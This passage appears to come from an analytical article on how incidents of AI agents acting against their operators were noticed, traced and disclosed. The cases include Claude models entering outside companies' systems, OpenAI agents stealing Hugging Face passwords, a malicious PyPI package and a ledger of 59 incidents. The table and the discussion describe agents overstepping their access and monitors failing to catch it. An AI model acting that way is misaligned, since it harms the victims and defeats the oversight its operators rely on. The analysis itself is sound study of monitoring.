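A review is also more likely to find an incident if the behaviour occurs often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident involving 10 of 122 runs during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. A reviewer who read 30 of the 122 runs at random would have had a better than 90% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. The same spot check would almost certainly have missed the much rarer incidents in Anthropic's July review.

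### Effects that people misread

People sometimes notice an effect quickly but mistake its cause. On 2 June, a moderator of a German wiki saw posts by AI agents and took them for spam. Outside researchers recognised the activity and reported it months later.

The moderator's explanation was reasonable given how common spam is. Suppose one unwanted post in 10,000 comes from an AI agent that has gone wrong, and a particular post has features that are 100 times as common in agents' posts as in spam. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent wrote it is about 1%. A moderator also has little reason to investigate, because an unwanted post needs removing whoever wrote it. The researchers, however, wanted to know where the posts had come from.

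Firewall alerts from Alibaba's training servers were reportedly the first sign that ROME, a model the company was training as an agent, was doing something it shouldn't. A firewall controls and records network traffic, so this was an effect-based alarm. Such an alert can identify the server but not the model's reason for connecting. But a company with both firewall and training records, which the wiki's moderator lacked, can compare their times to see what the model was doing when the traffic occurred.

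The same advantage explains why OpenAI could link its internal alerts to ExploitGym without outside help, while tracing the attack on Hugging Face required two companies. The table compares the cases with the clearest dates:

| Case | First effect | First alarm | Traced to the AI agent | What people or monitors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July: a server returned its passwords | Hugging Face's anomaly detection, within 58 hours | 20 July, nine days after the first theft | The alert did not page the staff on call |
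| PyPI package | A malicious package became available | PyPI's automated systems, after about an hour | 24 July, at most four months later | 15 systems had already run the package |
| Two other intrusions found in Anthropic's July review | Claude entered two companies' systems | None known before the review | 24 July, at most four months later | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open internet connection |
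| Intrusion found in August | January: Claude entered outside systems | None known before Anthropic's review | August, six to eight months later | The July search left out the transcripts |
| German wiki | Agents posted on the wiki | A moderator, on 2 June | Months later, by outside researchers | The moderator took the posts for spam |

In three of these five cases, an effect of the intrusion raised the alarm long before the intrusion was attributed. Hugging Face and PyPI could limit the harm without knowing whose model was responsible, but they could not stop the agent from attacking someone else. OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's own servers on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

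### Manifold's 59 incidents

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, has compiled a larger set of cases. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, Manifold's ledger contained 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The incidents occurred between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days.

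That figure measures how long the public waited, which includes much more than detection time. After noticing something wrong, a company may need to investigate, repair the flaw, warn the victims and decide whether to publish. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is too long but acknowledged that companies need time to fix vulnerabilities.

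According to Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed it publicly on 18 September, 110 to 140 days later, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google had already notified the companies and the US authorities, and said it had not published the incidents because the model had stopped. The delay before publication is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Google detected the intrusions.

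A company can also disclose an incident before anyone has traced it. The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed it after seven days, and OpenAI identified its models as the source after 12. Either number could go in a ledger, depending on which announcement counts as the disclosure. Disclosure time sets an upper limit on how long it took someone to notice an incident, but not on how long attribution took. Half of Manifold's incidents must therefore have been noticed within 70 days, and the median detection time could be far shorter.

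The cut-off date may also make disclosure look faster than it is. An incident that began on 1 September could appear in the ledger on 30 October only if someone disclosed it within 59 days. Suppose ten incidents began in January and ten on 1 September, and companies disclosed half of each group after 30 days and the other half after 200. The ledger would contain all ten January incidents but only the five fast disclosures from September. Slow disclosures would make up a third of the ledger, though they were half of the incidents.

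Published accounts often lack the information needed to compare monitors. Manifold found that only 24% of incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Without knowing which monitors were running, readers can't tell whether a monitor missed an incident or there was no monitor.

### Incidents missing from the record

Somebody eventually noticed every case so far. All four intrusions by Anthropic's models had already happened by 20 July, but on that date the company knew of none of them. It learned of them only because it searched its records. If a company never searches and its victims notice nothing, it will have no incidents to report.

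The known cases are also not fully independent. Hugging Face's alarm and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. Tech Trenches reports that OpenAI and Meta each disclosed another incident in early August, and that both involved unintended internet access in tests run by Irregular, as Anthropic's incidents had. Several of the cases therefore have the same technical cause. They are much better evidence of how one kind of test failed than of how often agents in ordinary use break into other systems.

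The direction of the resulting bias depends on how people look for intrusions. If they rely on victims' reports, they will mostly learn of intrusions with obvious effects. Suppose agents carry out 100 intrusions, of which 20 have obvious effects and 80 do not. If people discover 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, they will know of 18 intrusions with obvious effects and four without. Obvious effects would then appear in 82% of known intrusions but only 20% of all intrusions, so effect-based monitoring would look much more reliable than it is.

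Searching agents' transcripts can find intrusions that no victim noticed, but only among agents whose records a company keeps and chooses to search. Adding the intrusions that victims noticed would give a fuller list, but it would still leave out those that victims overlooked and no transcript search covered. The cases in the table can show how monitors and people missed particular intrusions, but not what share of all intrusions either would catch.
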